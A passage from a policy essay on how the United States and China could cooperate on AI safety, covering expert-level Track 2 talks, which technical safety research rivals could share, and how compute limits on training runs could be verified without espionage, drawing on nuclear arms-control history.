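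These experts can raise ideas that an official couldn't raise without seeming to concede them. Sun suggests using Track 2 to work out which strategic weapons besides nuclear ones should stay under human control. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants experts to break the systems and possible conflicts into individual steps and find the risk in each. An official would be reluctant to describe those steps to a rival, but retired officers could discuss them in general terms.

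Taking part can also be risky for researchers. Xiao says that direct meetings between Chinese and American researchers have become harder to arrange, and that people need to be able to participate without worrying about future travel or their institutions' reputations. She recommends online meetings and conferences in third countries. A government could ease these worries by promising not to penalise researchers for attending approved talks, which would require little of it, and others would easily notice if it broke the promise.

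Nuclear history offers some evidence that early contact between experts makes later cooperation easier. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that earlier contact between experts helped this cooperation succeed, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favour sharing. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, and they also differed in many other ways. Still, experts who have never met will find it harder to cooperate in an emergency.

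### Which technical work rivals could share

The best guide to the technical choices is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). They ask whether joint work would make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on researching verification and writing shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

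| Area | A lower-risk project | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | A way to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Learning about the other side's hardware and its weaknesses |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country or company slanting the standard in its own favour |
| Infrastructure | General software for running safety tests | Using shared computers to build more capable or harmful models |
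| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Learning how to draw out or improve a dangerous ability |

"AI safety" is too broad a category for a negotiator, because even evaluation methods differ in how safe they are to share. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers use techniques that get the best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step, which began as a simple instruction and improved results on many tasks. Sharing a new technique of this kind could make a rival's model more capable. Sharing a test for biased answers in Chinese and English would be much safer, and Chinese experts could contribute to it.

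Bucknall and colleagues all work at institutions in Europe and North America, so their ranking is a Western judgement of what both countries could share. Chinese experts might rank the areas differently. In particular, verification may seem safe to research but frightening to allow into one's own data centre.

### Inspection without espionage

Governments have often suspected that inspectors are spies, sometimes correctly. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights as espionage. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations teams looking for weapons in Iraq. China had its own bad experience in 1993, when the United States alleged that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none, but the United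 States declined to apologise.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that AI inspectors who enter a data centre to check its computing power may also see its hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems. Chen Yixin's fear of foreigners collecting data and the internet regulator's questions about Nvidia chips suggest that Beijing would distrust such inspections.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which China never joined, eventually made surveillance flights acceptable to its members. They agreed in advance on which sensors the aircraft could carry and how much detail those sensors could record. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own. The observing country could therefore confirm certain facts without being free to look for others. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so good technical rules did not protect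 it from a change of policy.

A limit on training could work in a similar way. Suppose two countries agree that no training run may exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, could perform at most

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

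An inspector could confirm that the run had stayed below the limit in that form of arithmetic by checking the type and number of chips and the run's dates, without seeing the model, its data or its code. The rules would have to cover hidden chips, which the count would miss, and developers who link several data centres or use faster, less precise arithmetic.

Even a simple count of chips might worry China, because if some had been smuggled, their serial numbers could help Washington trace the smugglers. An agreement would probably have to forbid that use of the records or grant an amnesty for chips already installed. Either concession would be painful for the United States, which is another reason safety talks cannot stay separate from export controls indefinitely.

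Bucknall and colleagues point out that a country helping to build verification equipment could hide a "verification backdoor" in it and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools openly and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Joint development would also address the Chinese fear that American-made monitoring equipment might do more than its maker admits.

American and Soviet scientists tested this kind of cooperation in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States and China have done nothing comparable for AI, and methods for verifying computing power through hardware are still immature. The two countries could begin with a purpose-built data centre in a third country, where neither would risk exposing secrets.

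### What Americans could lose

American critics of such proposals worry about losing leverage, because chips are one of the few things Beijing wants from Washington, and a government that relaxes its chip controls to show goodwill has less to bargain with afterwards. This is a good argument against unilateral concessions, but not against equal duties or an incident channel, which leave the controls in place. It also supports staged exchanges in which China must act before it gets more chips.

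Patell and Guest answer the related complaint that reassurance is a favour to an adversary. They write that reassurance is meant to make a costly war less likely, which benefits the United States. They note that Washington sometimes chose nuclear forces that made the balance more stable during the Cold War, instead of forces better suited to winning. A critic could reply that China is unlikely to start a war over AI, which would make reassurance less valuable.

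Leaked technology is a more serious problem because much safety research also makes AI more useful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique can teach a model to follow American values or those of the Chinese Communist Party. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help developers who are short of chips.

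Safer technology can also encourage people to take more risks. American officials decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because they feared it would then keep the weapons at a higher state of readiness. Similarly, China might put a more controllable model into a weapon before the model was reliable enough. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of what Americans know, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

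RAND therefore prefers talks on risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It notes that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's existing AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025. But talks on subjects that give away little also tend to reveal little about American motives, because a United States trying to contain China would have no reason to refuse them. Americans who want to change Chinese minds will have to risk something, and they could do so without giving China any technology by accepting equal limits on their own companies.

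Beijing could also use talks to gain time, much as it completed a series of nuclear tests before signing the test ban in 1996. Another year of meetings would do the United States little harm if American labs keep working and the chip controls stay in force, but China would benefit from delay if Washington suspended the controls in return for a promise to negotiate. Concessions should therefore follow completed steps, and each step should have a date.

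Americans face the same problem of evidence as the Chinese negotiator in the example. They can learn little about Beijing's intentions from its attendance at a meeting, because a government that was stalling would attend too. They would learn more if Chinese labs published the results of testing their models for biological and chemical dangers, since the leading labs had released none as of 2025. Beijing could order the labs to publish the results without the dangerous details, and it would face some embarrassment if the models did badly.
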